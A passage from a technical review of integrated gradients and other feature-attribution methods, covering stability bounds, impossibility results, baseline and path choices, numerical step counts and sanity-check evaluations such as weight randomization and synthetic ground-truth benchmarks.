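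Monotonicity would help. If the score never falls when income rises, a positive attribution for an income above the baseline can't mislead about the direction of the effect, although further increases in income may leave the score unchanged. Some lenders could design their models to have this property.

Smoothness helps too. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance between any two points. A point at position $\alpha$ on the path is $(1 - \alpha)\lVert x - x' \rVert$ away from the input, and averaging this distance over the path gives half the total. The average slope used by integrated gradients therefore satisfies

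$$\left|\frac{\mathrm{IG}_i(x)}{x_i - x'_i} - \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)\right| \leq \frac{L}{2}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert .$$

For $x^2$, $L$ is 2. Between a baseline of 1 and an input of 0.5, the average slope is 1.5 and the bound is 0.5, so the slope at the input must be between 1 and 2. The actual slope is 1. The model $g_0$ has no such $L$, because its slope jumps at 0.9. For a large image network with a black baseline, the input is far from the baseline and the gradient changes rapidly, so the bound is probably too loose to be useful.

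Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion from a different definition of usefulness. They start with the set of all functions the model could be, given its output at one input and what someone already knows about it. They call an explanation informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one, where complexity means how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

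By this standard, even the exact gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with bounded output. One can give such a function any gradient at the input by changing it only in a tiny region around that point, leaving its values on a sample of other inputs unchanged. The gradient is also uninformative for functions that are linear except for tiny, steep wiggles, because it measures the slope of the wiggle at one point rather than the overall trend. SHAP is uninformative for unrestricted decision trees.

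These proofs use the gradient at a single input, so they don't directly cover integrated gradients. The idea still seems to carry over, because with two or more features the integration path is only a line through the input space, and one can change a function near that line while leaving it mostly unchanged elsewhere.

Günther and colleagues also prove that gradients become informative when both the gradients and the function's curvature are small, and that SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. Another option is to guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. They conclude that a developer who wants to use local explanations for audits or legal duties should also disclose how simple or stable the model is. Without this information, they consider current explanations meaningless for these purposes. Their theorems cover particular function classes, so they don't support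 that claim for every trained network.

### When a small change in the input flips the attributions

Smoothness also determines how stable the attributions are. Lundstrom and colleagues consider two inputs, $x$ and $\bar{x}$, with the same baseline. Let $M$ be the largest size of the slope with respect to feature $i$, let $L$ be as above, and let feature $i$ range from $a_i$ to $b_i$. They prove that

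$$|\mathrm{IG}_i(x) - \mathrm{IG}_i(\bar{x})| \leq \left(M + \frac{|b_i - a_i|}{2}L\right)\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert .$$

The first term covers the change in the feature's distance from its baseline, multiplied by a slope of at most $M$. The second covers the change in the slopes. At position $\alpha$, the two paths are $\alpha\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert$ apart, so their slopes differ by at most $L$ times that distance. The average of $\alpha$ is ½, and the feature can be at most $|b_i - a_i|$ from its baseline.

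ReLU networks, whose gradients jump, may have no such limit, as the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ showed. The counterexample in the proof is the absolute difference between two features, which a network can compute with two hidden units:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

From a baseline of $(0, 0)$, consider inputs just above and just below the diagonal:

| Input | Output | IG for $x_1$ | IG for $x_2$ |
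|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1.001)$ | 0.001 | −1 | 1.001 |
| $(1, 0.999)$ | 0.001 | 1 | −0.999 |

(The proof in the paper swaps the two signs for $x_1$, but the difference of 2 is correct.) The outputs are identical and the inputs are almost the same, but both attributions change sign. Moving the inputs closer together doesn't reduce the jump for $x_1$.

The jump occurs because the crease in the function runs along the whole path to $(1, 1)$. A path that crosses a crease at a single point doesn't cause a jump, because the crossing point moves gradually as the input changes. For a unit in the first layer, the crease is where the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias is zero, so with an all-zero baseline it can contain a whole path only if the bias is exactly zero.

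Biases therefore prevent many exact jumps, but a small bias may still leave a steep change. If the example uses $x_1 - x_2 - 0.01$ instead of $x_1 - x_2$, lowering $x_2$ from 0.99 to 0.98 while $x_1$ stays at 1 raises the attribution to $x_1$ from −1 to 0. For a smooth model, the bound rules out such steep changes only if $M$ and $L$ are small. Stability also doesn't make an attribution informative, since a method that always returned the same numbers would be perfectly stable.

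### Replies and other impossibility results

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes a network that attributes its output to groups of features, calls the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues unsurprising because a linear explanation can't capture a highly nonlinear model. But a single bend is enough to produce the conflict between $g_1$ and $g_0$, so the model need not be very complicated. *Sum-of-Parts* gives a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also shows that attributions to whole groups can succeed where attributions to single features fail. For the product $x_1x_2$, treating the two features as one group removes the need to divide the output between them, though someone still has to choose the groups.

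*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also concerns correlated features, but it compares different models trained for the same task. Suppose two features are nearly interchangeable, and two equally good models each rely mostly on a different one. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, so it can't also be stable across models. Leaving the two features tied would avoid the conflict, but the ranking would then be incomplete, since a complete ranking orders every pair. The proof takes four lines, and the researchers checked it in the proof-checking language Lean. They propose averaging the attributions over many models, which gives such features similar scores and no longer ranks them against each other. This makes sense for learning about the data, but an applicant whom one model rejected needs to know about that model.

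Another mistake is to treat an attribution as evidence that a feature is associated with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but still help the model predict it. Suppose $x_1$ is the target plus noise, and $x_2$ is a measurement of the same noise. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the target exactly. Relative to a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives $x_2$ an attribution of $-x_2$, although $x_2$ alone carries no information about the target. This attribution correctly describes the model, which does use $x_2$, but if the target were a disease, a doctor would be wrong to conclude that $x_2$ is a sign of it.

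### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model on relevant inputs. To learn whether a higher income would raise the score, one can enter several higher incomes and look at the scores. They found that this approach can outperform many complex attribution methods.

Rarer behaviour takes more runs to detect. If 5% of the possible changes in the chosen range lower the score, a hundred random trials will miss all of them with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Each feature also needs its own trials, whereas integrated gradients covers all features at once.

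Direct queries also require someone to specify the change. A higher income might come with a new job, and the model may count a short time in that job against the applicant. Changing only the income would then give the correct output for that change but leave out the effect of the new job.

A related response is to learn attributions for a specific task. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns scores that rank a language model's internal components. Each training step keeps a random number of the highest-ranked components, largely replaces the activations of the rest with activations from another text, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original behaviour. One of the two reasons the paper gives for why the impossibility theorem doesn't apply is that the method only produces an ordering, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and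 the scores need not satisfy completeness.

This reason is weak, because discarding the total can't add information. Adding a constant to ordinary integrated gradients attributions doesn't change their order either, and any test that uses the order is still based on the attributions. Arora, Acharya and colleagues also prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, their scores equal, on average, a centred version of integrated gradients. Their other reason, which they consider more substantial, is that the training optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had suggested. The theorem doesn't apply to scores trained this way, because they come from repeatedly testing the behaviour in question. But they are informative only about that behaviour and the replacement texts used in training.

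## Experiments on the choice of baseline and path

Completeness holds for every baseline, so it can't tell anyone which baseline to use. The choice depends on what the user wants to compare the input with. For photographs, researchers have tried at least the following:

| Baseline | Question behind the comparison | Pixels that get zero |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | What does the light in the picture add to the score? | Black ones |
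| Plain image in the average colour | Why does the score differ from that of a blank picture? | Those of the average colour |
| Blurred copy | What does the fine detail add? | Those that match their surroundings |
| Random noise | Why does the score differ from that of static? | Those that happen to match the noise |
| Training examples, averaged | Why does the score differ from the usual one? | None in particular |
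| An example of another class | Why this label and not that one? | Those that the two pictures share |

The last column follows from the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula, which is zero wherever input and baseline agree.

The same choice arises with other kinds of data. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applies IG to a network that detects depression from recordings of brain activity, using two baselines. One is a flat signal of zeros, which represents no activity. The other is random noise with the same mean and variance as the training recordings, which preserves the signal's overall strength but removes its patterns over time. A network that responds only to signal strength would probably get large attributions with the first baseline and small ones with the second.

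A baseline from another class is suited to explaining why the network chose one class over another, such as "zebra" over "horse". *GANMEX*, a method from 2021, uses a generative network to produce such baselines. A picture of a horse has a low zebra score, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, but it is full of signal, which they advise against. Researchers who study language models make a similar comparison with contrasting prompts.

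### Why black pixels get zero

Because of the factor $x_i - x'_i$, a black baseline can hide parts of the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed this with the image classifier Inception V4, where IG left out the black parts of a killer whale in a photograph. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a similar problem with a blackbird. Using another single colour as the baseline hides pixels of that colour instead.

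Averaging the attributions from a black and a white baseline, as a TensorFlow tutorial does, can still give zero attribution to pixels that affect the output. In a linear model, a pixel with coefficient $w$ and value $x$ between 0 and 1 gets $wx$ from the black baseline and $w(x - 1)$ from the white one. The average is $w(x - \tfrac12)$, which is zero for a mid-grey pixel whatever the value of $w$.

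Sturmfels and colleagues also describe a medical model in which very low blood sugar signals danger. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients would attribute none of the risk to a blood sugar of zero, even though that level would be fatal. Zero is a poor way to represent a missing measurement here because it is a meaningful value.

They then compared four alternatives for images, using 500 integration steps. Each avoids one problem and brings another:

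- The maximum-distance baseline makes every pixel as different as possible from the input, so no pixel gets zero merely for its colour. But the result is a crude negative of the photograph, in which the object may still be visible.
- A blurred copy hides the object in a way that people find natural. It favours fine detail, because the inside of an evenly coloured object barely changes when blurred.
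- Uniform random noise has no preferred colour, but some pixels match the input by chance, which leaves gaps in the map unless one averages over many draws.
- Noise centred on the input has the same problem, and the user must also choose how much noise to add.

The comparison was visual and used four photographs. The maps showed only absolute values, so a viewer couldn't tell whether a pixel had raised or lowered the score.

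### Baselines in 2026

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports measurements on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, a small image classifier. The score, DiffID, is higher if restoring the highest-ranked pixels quickly raises the network's output and removing them quickly lowers it. Guided IG, explained below, takes a different path, and Spectral IG is the paper's own method.

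| Method | Zero baseline | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the baseline nearly doubles the score of plain IG. It also changes the ranking, since Guided IG is well ahead of IG with a zero baseline but slightly behind with a blurred one. Comparing a new path with IG from a black image may therefore mostly measure the weakness of that baseline. The test itself also requires choosing a replacement for removed pixels. Sarpong and Commey point out that the result depends on this choice, so an attribution baseline may score well partly because it resembles the replacement.

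Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. They regard dependence on the baseline as a fault only if researchers don't report the baseline or present their attributions as the only correct ones. Their ten-item checklist includes the exact output, the grouping and display of features, the baseline, the path and its number of steps, and at least one test each of faithfulness and stability. The display matters because it involves choices such as using absolute values, as in the 2020 maps.

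Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend black as the default baseline. They argue that an image with all pixels at zero is the natural reference for a picture, much as the road is for the speed of a car. They also reject the advice to look for a baseline with a score near zero. Their main example is DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects. DETR returns boxes and class scores even for a black image, and it would be very hard to find an image that makes all these outputs zero. They therefore fix the input baseline first, accept whatever output it produces, and explain the difference between that output and the output for the actual image.

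This is a sensible reading of completeness, but the argument for black is weaker. Many image networks subtract an average colour from every pixel before the first layer, so an array of zeros fed to that layer represents a grey image rather than a black one.

Cui and Fan judge attributions by how far their sum is from the change in output. They applied the straight-line version of IG for hidden layers, with a black image as the baseline, to 1,194 images from COCO, a standard collection for object detection. They used 256 steps, or 2,000 for images where the error exceeded half of the output change. The remaining error in the class probability was 0.27 when they started from an early part of the network and 0.029 when they started from a later part. The first error is large, since a probability can't change by more than 1. They also tested VGG, a simpler classifier, on 5,000 ImageNet images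 with 256 steps. The errors in the score before the softmax were between 0.08 and 0.18.

These figures measure only the accuracy of the total. Every baseline would pass with enough steps, so the test can't show whether a black baseline is better than a blurred copy of the input.

### Expected gradients

Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, replaces the single baseline with a distribution $D$, usually the training data. It averages IG over baselines drawn from $D$:

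$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

The expected gradients attributions add up to $F(x)$ minus the average score over $D$, so they can differ from IG attributions computed from the average input. Suppose a model scores risk as $(x - 5)^2$, where $x$ is blood sugar, and the training data contain the values 3, 5 and 7. For a patient at 5, IG from the average value gives 0, because the patient is at the baseline. Expected gradients gives $0 - (4 + 0 + 4)/3 \approx -2.7$, because the patient's normal blood sugar gives a lower risk than the average over the training data. IG from the average value doesn't show this, because that value is also normal.

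The method needs $K \times M$ gradients for $M$ baselines with $K$ steps each. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains uncertainty in language models, used 128 reference inputs, with 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradients. Another estimate uses less compute by drawing a new baseline and a new $\alpha$ for each gradient, so the user can stop after any number of draws. Its random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

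*FRInGe* (2026) says that averaging over baselines makes the results more stable and less dependent on any one baseline. The user still has to choose the distribution, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this merely postpones the problem. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that expected gradients often assigns too much importance to irrelevant background. This is plausible, because a background pixel will differ from the same pixel in almost every training photograph. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is then rarely zero, so even small gradients in the background add to the attribution map.

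### Inputs unlike any in training

A training photograph is a realistic baseline, but the images along the path from it to the input usually aren't realistic. The midpoint between a photograph of a whale and one of a street, for example, is a double exposure of the two. The path from a black baseline passes through images too dark to appear in a normal photo collection, and in text the path passes through points between word embeddings that don't correspond to any word.

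Training constrains a network's behaviour on inputs like those in the data. On other inputs the network also returns a score and a gradient, but nothing in training made them sensible. IG gives these gradients the same weight as those near the input. The attributions correctly describe how the function changes along the line from the baseline to the input, but part of that change may be unrelated to how the network handles real pictures.

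One remedy is to use a generative model to keep the path close to real data. Sarpong and Commey note that the user then has to validate that model as well.

### Guided IG and Blur IG

Guided IG, introduced in 2021, is designed to reduce noise in attribution maps. According to Lundstrom and colleagues, its developers blamed speckled maps on sharp fluctuations of the gradient that build up along the straight path. Guided IG instead builds its path step by step. At each step it computes the gradient, picks the features with the smallest slopes among those that haven't reached their final values, and moves them towards those values. Pixels to which the score is very sensitive therefore move late. (Sarpong and Commey describe the opposite order, with the steepest features first.) Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) object in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* that avoiding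 steep regions discards useful signal along with the noise.

Like every path method, Guided IG keeps completeness. Sarpong and Commey list symmetry as the axiom it gives up, but that happens only if the program breaks a tie between interchangeable features by moving just one of them. The clearer loss is linearity, which their table lists as satisfied. Take

$$F = x_1x_2 + 2x_2, \qquad G = -2x_2, \qquad F + G = x_1x_2,$$

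from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. For both $F$ and $G$, $x_1$ has the smaller slope and moves first, which gives attributions of $(0, 3)$ and $(0, -2)$. These add up to $(0, 1)$. But for $x_1x_2$ the two features move together and get ½ each. Linearity fails because the path depends on the function.

Blur IG, from 2020, changes the baseline because its developers worried that a baseline such as a black image brings in information of its own. Its path starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually removes the blur. To get a pixel's attribution, the method multiplies the pixel's slope by its change in brightness at each stage and adds up the results.

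Blur IG satisfies completeness relative to the blurred copy. It also satisfies linearity, because its path doesn't depend on the network. It doesn't satisfy symmetry, because two pixels can have the same value in the photograph and in the blurred copy but different neighbours, which give them different values in between. This may matter little for image networks, since few of them treat two pixels as interchangeable. A pixel can also get brighter and then darker as the blur disappears, so the uniqueness theorems, which consider only monotone paths, don't cover Blur IG.

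Myana and colleagues tested both methods on six networks, three convolutional and three transformer-based, with 200 steps and ImageNet photographs. They used an insertion test, a deletion test and the accuracy information curve, which restores pixels to a blurred image and compares accuracy with the amount of information restored. The table counts the networks on which each method beat plain IG:

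| Method | Insertion | Accuracy information curve | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Blur IG | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Neither altered path is a general improvement in these tests, and both require more computation per step. Blur IG blurs the image at every step. Guided IG needs the gradient at one point before it can choose the next, so the points can't go through the network as a batch. These results come from a paper that proposes a competing method. The tests also use only the ranking of pixels, so they can't detect a reduction in noise that leaves the ranking unchanged.

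*IG2* (2024) builds its path by repeated gradient steps and reports a similar trade-off. Small steps gave cleaner attributions that covered only a few important features, while large steps covered more of them but made the attributions noisy again.

### Changing the weights on a straight path

*IDGI* (2023) traces much of the noise to the calculation at each step. Each step has a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. To a first approximation, the perpendicular part doesn't change the output, but it still produces positive and negative attributions that cancel in the total. IDGI drops this part and divides each change in output among the inputs in proportion to their squared gradients.

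In tests by Myana and colleagues, IDGI beat plain IG in 17 of 18 comparisons, but it measures something different. For the function $x_1 - x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, IG gives 2 to the first feature and −1 to the second. IDGI gives ½ to each, because the slopes have equal size and the output rises by 1. The second feature therefore gets a positive share even though it lowered the output. A black pixel can also get a share when the baseline is black, because the weights don't depend on how far a feature has moved.

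Myana and colleagues' own method evens out the weights with a softmax of the squared slopes divided by a temperature. They report attributions about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method, with rankings about as good. But a softmax never returns zero, so the method can give attribution to unused features, which violates sensitivity(b). If the output is simply $x_1$, and $x_1$ and an unused feature $x_2$ both go from 0 to 1, their recommended temperature of 3 gives $x_1$ 0.58 of the attribution and $x_2$ 0.42. Some of the method's stability therefore comes from spreading attribution evenly regardless of how the features affect the output.

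Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the formula of IG but draw the baseline at random from the straight path itself. A baseline at position $s$ leaves only the stretch from $s$ to 1, so the gradient at $\alpha$ counts only if $s$ is below $\alpha$. If $s$ is uniform, this happens with probability $\alpha$, and the average over all baselines is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

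This takes no more computation than ordinary IG. The attributions now add up to $F(x)$ minus the average score along the path, so completeness no longer holds in its usual form.

Kamalov and colleagues prove that if the gradient contains independent random noise, the new weights cut the variance of an attribution to a third. They confirm this by adding noise to the gradients of three functions, each with three variables. In 1,000 trials for $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, the variance fell from 0.0099 to 0.0033. But the attributions for this function also fall by half, because $\alpha$ averages ½. The typical error falls only to 58% of its former size, so it grows by about 15% relative to the attribution.

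The weights are also largest near the end of the path, where saturated functions are flat. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from 0 to 2, path-sampled IG gives ¼ instead of 1. For the GoogLeNet photographs whose scores levelled off at about a fifth of full brightness, most of the rise in the score would get a weight below 0.2. Kamalov and colleagues didn't test the method on a trained network.

### Too few steps and rough gradients

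The sum that replaces the integral is accurate if the gradient changes little between neighbouring points. Rough gradients can defeat it:

$$F(x) = x + 0.01\sin(200\pi x), \qquad \text{from } 0 \text{ to } 1.$$

The ripple changes the output by at most 0.01, but its slope varies between −6.28 and 6.28. With 100 equal steps, every point falls where the ripple rises most steeply, and the calculation returns 7.28 instead of 1. Fifty steps give the same wrong answer, so doubling the number of steps from 50 to 100 would not reveal the error, but the completeness check does. In the earlier example $x_1^2 + 2x_2 - x_2^2$, only doubling the steps revealed the error, so it is worth using both checks.

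The number of steps needed varies widely. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found 128 sufficient when compared with a calculation using 300. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 on language models. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the gap in the total hardly changed beyond about 500 steps. Qwen converged more slowly, and the researchers used 1,000.

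Inputs to the same network can also need different numbers of steps, as the extra steps for some references in *XU-RS* and for some images in Cui and Fan's experiment suggest. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, every contribution was exactly zero for 179 of 1,012 images at 8 steps, and for 38 images at 16. A fixed number of steps that works on average can therefore fail badly for particular inputs, and the software default of 50 is low for most of the networks above.

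### When the whole path is flat

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that IG can miss a feature's influence altogether. Their example is

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2),$$

with baseline $(-1,-1)$ and input $(0,0)$. The ReLU is off along the entire path, so every gradient is zero and both attributions are zero. Yet at $(2.1, 0)$ the output is 0.1, so the features clearly can affect it.

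The calculation is correct, but the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no change to divide among the features, and zero for each is the natural result. If the input is $(2.1, 0)$, the path from the same baseline crosses the bend near its end, and IG gives about 0.076 and 0.024, which add up to 0.1. A continuous function whose gradient is zero all along a path has the same output at both ends.

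Pramanik and colleagues extend the objection to smooth, nearly flat functions, where IG can be very small. Completeness answers this objection too, because the attributions sum to the change in output, so their total is small only if that change is small. With $\log(1 + e^z)$ in place of the ReLU and $z = x_1 + x_2 - 2$, the output rises from 0.018 to 0.127 on the same path, and IG attributes half of the rise to each feature.

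Their alternative combines the curvature of the output with the effect of masking each word. It would do no better on their own ReLU example, because the curvature at $(0,0)$ is zero and masking a feature by setting it to zero changes nothing when both features are already zero. They also report that IG put more weight on an irrelevant passage than on the one containing the answer in four language models. Their method scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on this test, but their definition of the score allows at most 1, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

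In the ReLU example, Pramanik and colleagues ask what would happen if $x_1$ rose to 2.1. A different baseline, $(2.1, 0)$, suits that question. With this baseline and the input $(0, 0)$, IG attributes −0.1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. The −0.1 means that the output is 0.1 lower than it would be if $x_1$ were 2.1.

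## Tests on networks and data where the right answer is known

A strange attribution map can mean that the method is wrong or that the network is doing something strange. When IG highlighted dust and smudges in Biswas and colleagues' retinal images, nobody could tell from the maps alone which it was. For an ordinary trained network, we don't know the correct attributions. An outline of the object in a photograph can't be used as the correct answer, because the network may also use the background, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out.

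Some researchers therefore test for properties that a good method should have regardless of what the network does. Others build the network or the data so that they know the right answer in advance.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers and compared the saliency maps before and after. They started at the output and worked back toward the input, in 17 stages for the classifier Inception v3. A map that doesn't change can't help anyone debug a network, because it doesn't depend on what the network learned.

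As the network's layers were randomized in stages from the top down, plain gradient maps changed, while guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map throughout. In the IG maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages. The rank correlation between IG attributions before and after randomization stayed high when it was computed on absolute values, but when the signs were kept, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

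In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels so a network could only memorise them. IG maps of handwritten digits from such a network still showed the digit, though many attributions had changed sign. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

The input image is visible in IG attribution maps because IG multiplies the average slope by the input's difference from the baseline. For a linear model with a zero baseline, the attribution is $w_i x_i$. (The paper's derivation has a stray factor of ½.) At the input $(1, 0.1)$, the weights $(0.5, -0.8)$ give attributions of 0.5 and −0.08, and the weights $(-0.6, 0.4)$ give −0.6 and 0.04. Both features have opposite signs in the two models, but a map of absolute values shows a bright first pixel and a dark second one for both.

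Two of the inventors of IG had already replied to an earlier version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, blamed the missing signs and the black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels get zero from any network. If a fraction $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the rest are unrelated positive numbers, the expected rank correlation is approximately

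$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}.$$

This is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when four fifths are, so two unrelated maps would look almost identical by this measure.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. They got nearly the same figure, 0.424, by multiplying digit images by random vectors, so the shared input probably explains the remaining correlation. They also noted that the attributions summed to almost zero once the network was random, but this isn't visible in a map rescaled to full brightness.

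So IG does respond to the weights, and the failure came mainly from how its maps were drawn and compared. That still matters, because people usually look at the drawn map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the rank correlation for IG on an Inception network fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized.

### Objections to the randomisation test

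Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed failures on the original test to its choice of task. If an image contains only a digit, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to the digit, so two correct maps would look alike. They designed tasks to avoid this, including one in which each image paired an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. The trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the untrained network's map covered both objects. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. They didn't test IG, but their objection to the original test applies to any method.

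The test can also reward a bad method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined a common measure of similarity between maps, the structural similarity index (SSIM). One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. For two maps of unrelated noise the covariance is about zero, so the similarity is very low, and low similarity counts as success. A method that drew fresh noise every time would get an excellent score.

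Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If a pixel doesn't affect the output of the lower layers, it can't affect the layers above them, so IG must give it zero both before and after the randomisation. In ResNet-34, an image classifier whose connections skip layers, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed correlated with the original ones after a layer was randomised, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

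Recent papers still run the test, but with more caution. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the work by Binder and colleagues, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a medical-imaging network, IG maps changed more than those of the other methods after full randomisation, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 between the old and new maps. A map built into the network kept a cosine similarity of 0.963, but its highest-ranked tenth of patches before and after randomisation had an overlap of only 0.109, about what chance would give. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on the measure used.

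### Shifted inputs and small alterations

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it. The outputs don't change, so one would expect the attributions to stay the same. Suppose two pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, the model is $x_1 + x_2$, and the input is $(0.2, 0.8)$. Subtracting 1 from each pixel changes the input to $(-0.8, -0.2)$, and the adjusted model is $z_1 + z_2 + 2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the shifted pixels.

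| Baseline | IG before the shift | IG after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros both times | 0.2 and 0.8 | −0.8 and −0.2 |
| Black both times | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

With zeros as the baseline, the larger attribution moves to the other pixel because zero now represents white. IG passes if the baseline shifts along with the input, as affine scale invariance requires. The attributions in the first row change because the two calculations use different reference images, not because the formula is wrong, but the change can mislead anyone who relies on a software default of zeros.

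In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for changes to an image that are too small to notice and leave the prediction the same but alter the attribution map. Sarpong and Commey now consider it well documented that such manipulation can produce arbitrary maps. The absolute difference of two features shows how this can happen with IG, because a small change that reverses which feature is larger flips the sign of both attributions.

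An altered map isn't necessarily wrong, though. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives 1 and 0 at $(1, 0.99)$, and 0 and 1 at $(0.99, 1)$. The output is 1 both times, but a different feature determines it, so the attributions ought to change. An attack shows that someone could tamper with an explanation, but not whether the method or the network causes the weakness. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) changes the network by training image classifiers on adversarially altered images and smoothing their internal feature maps, then examines the resulting gradients and IG maps.

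### Removing pixels and retraining

Deletion tests remove the highest-ranked pixels and check how much the model's score drops. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that an image with holes in it is unlike the training data. The score may therefore drop because the image is unusual, regardless of what the deleted pixels showed.

As a remedy, Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018 to also delete the top-ranked pixels from the training images and train a new classifier on what was left. If the map had found the important pixels, the new classifier should do much worse. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), which describes the procedure, reports that many methods failed this test or the randomisation test.

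But the new classifier is a different network. Suppose the original model is $x_1$, and the data contain a second feature, $x_2$, that always equals $x_1$. IG correctly gives all the attribution to $x_1$. If $x_1$ is deleted and the model is retrained, the new model uses $x_2$ and loses no accuracy, so a correct attribution fails the test. Neighbouring pixels in photographs often carry much the same information, so the problem is probably common. The test measures how much information the deleted pixels add to the rest of the image, which is a property of the data.

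### Planting the answer in the data

With artificial data, researchers can decide which features determine the label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places coloured circles, squares and triangles on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shape as the correct attribution map. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) uses labels that follow logical rules. Every method it tested missed some of the necessary information, although IG was among the three best. The paper concludes that a single value for each input is a poor explanation without further context.

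For text, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) provides a dataset on subject–verb agreement. In phrases like "the keys to the cabinet", the correct verb form depends on "keys", so a good attribution should presumably give more weight to that word than to "cabinet".

All of these tests rely on the network having learned the intended rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to 100% accuracy on images designed so that objects at the centre and at the edge both counted towards the label, but the network used only the objects at the edge. A correct attribution method would have scored lower for leaving out the objects at the centre.

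One can instead measure what the trained network uses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend FunnyBirds, an earlier collection of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. The training images include birds with parts missing, so removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar picture. The drop in the score when a part is removed serves as the correct importance of that part. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues apply the idea to silhouettes, time series and tables, test nine methods including IG, and report significant limitations in current methods.

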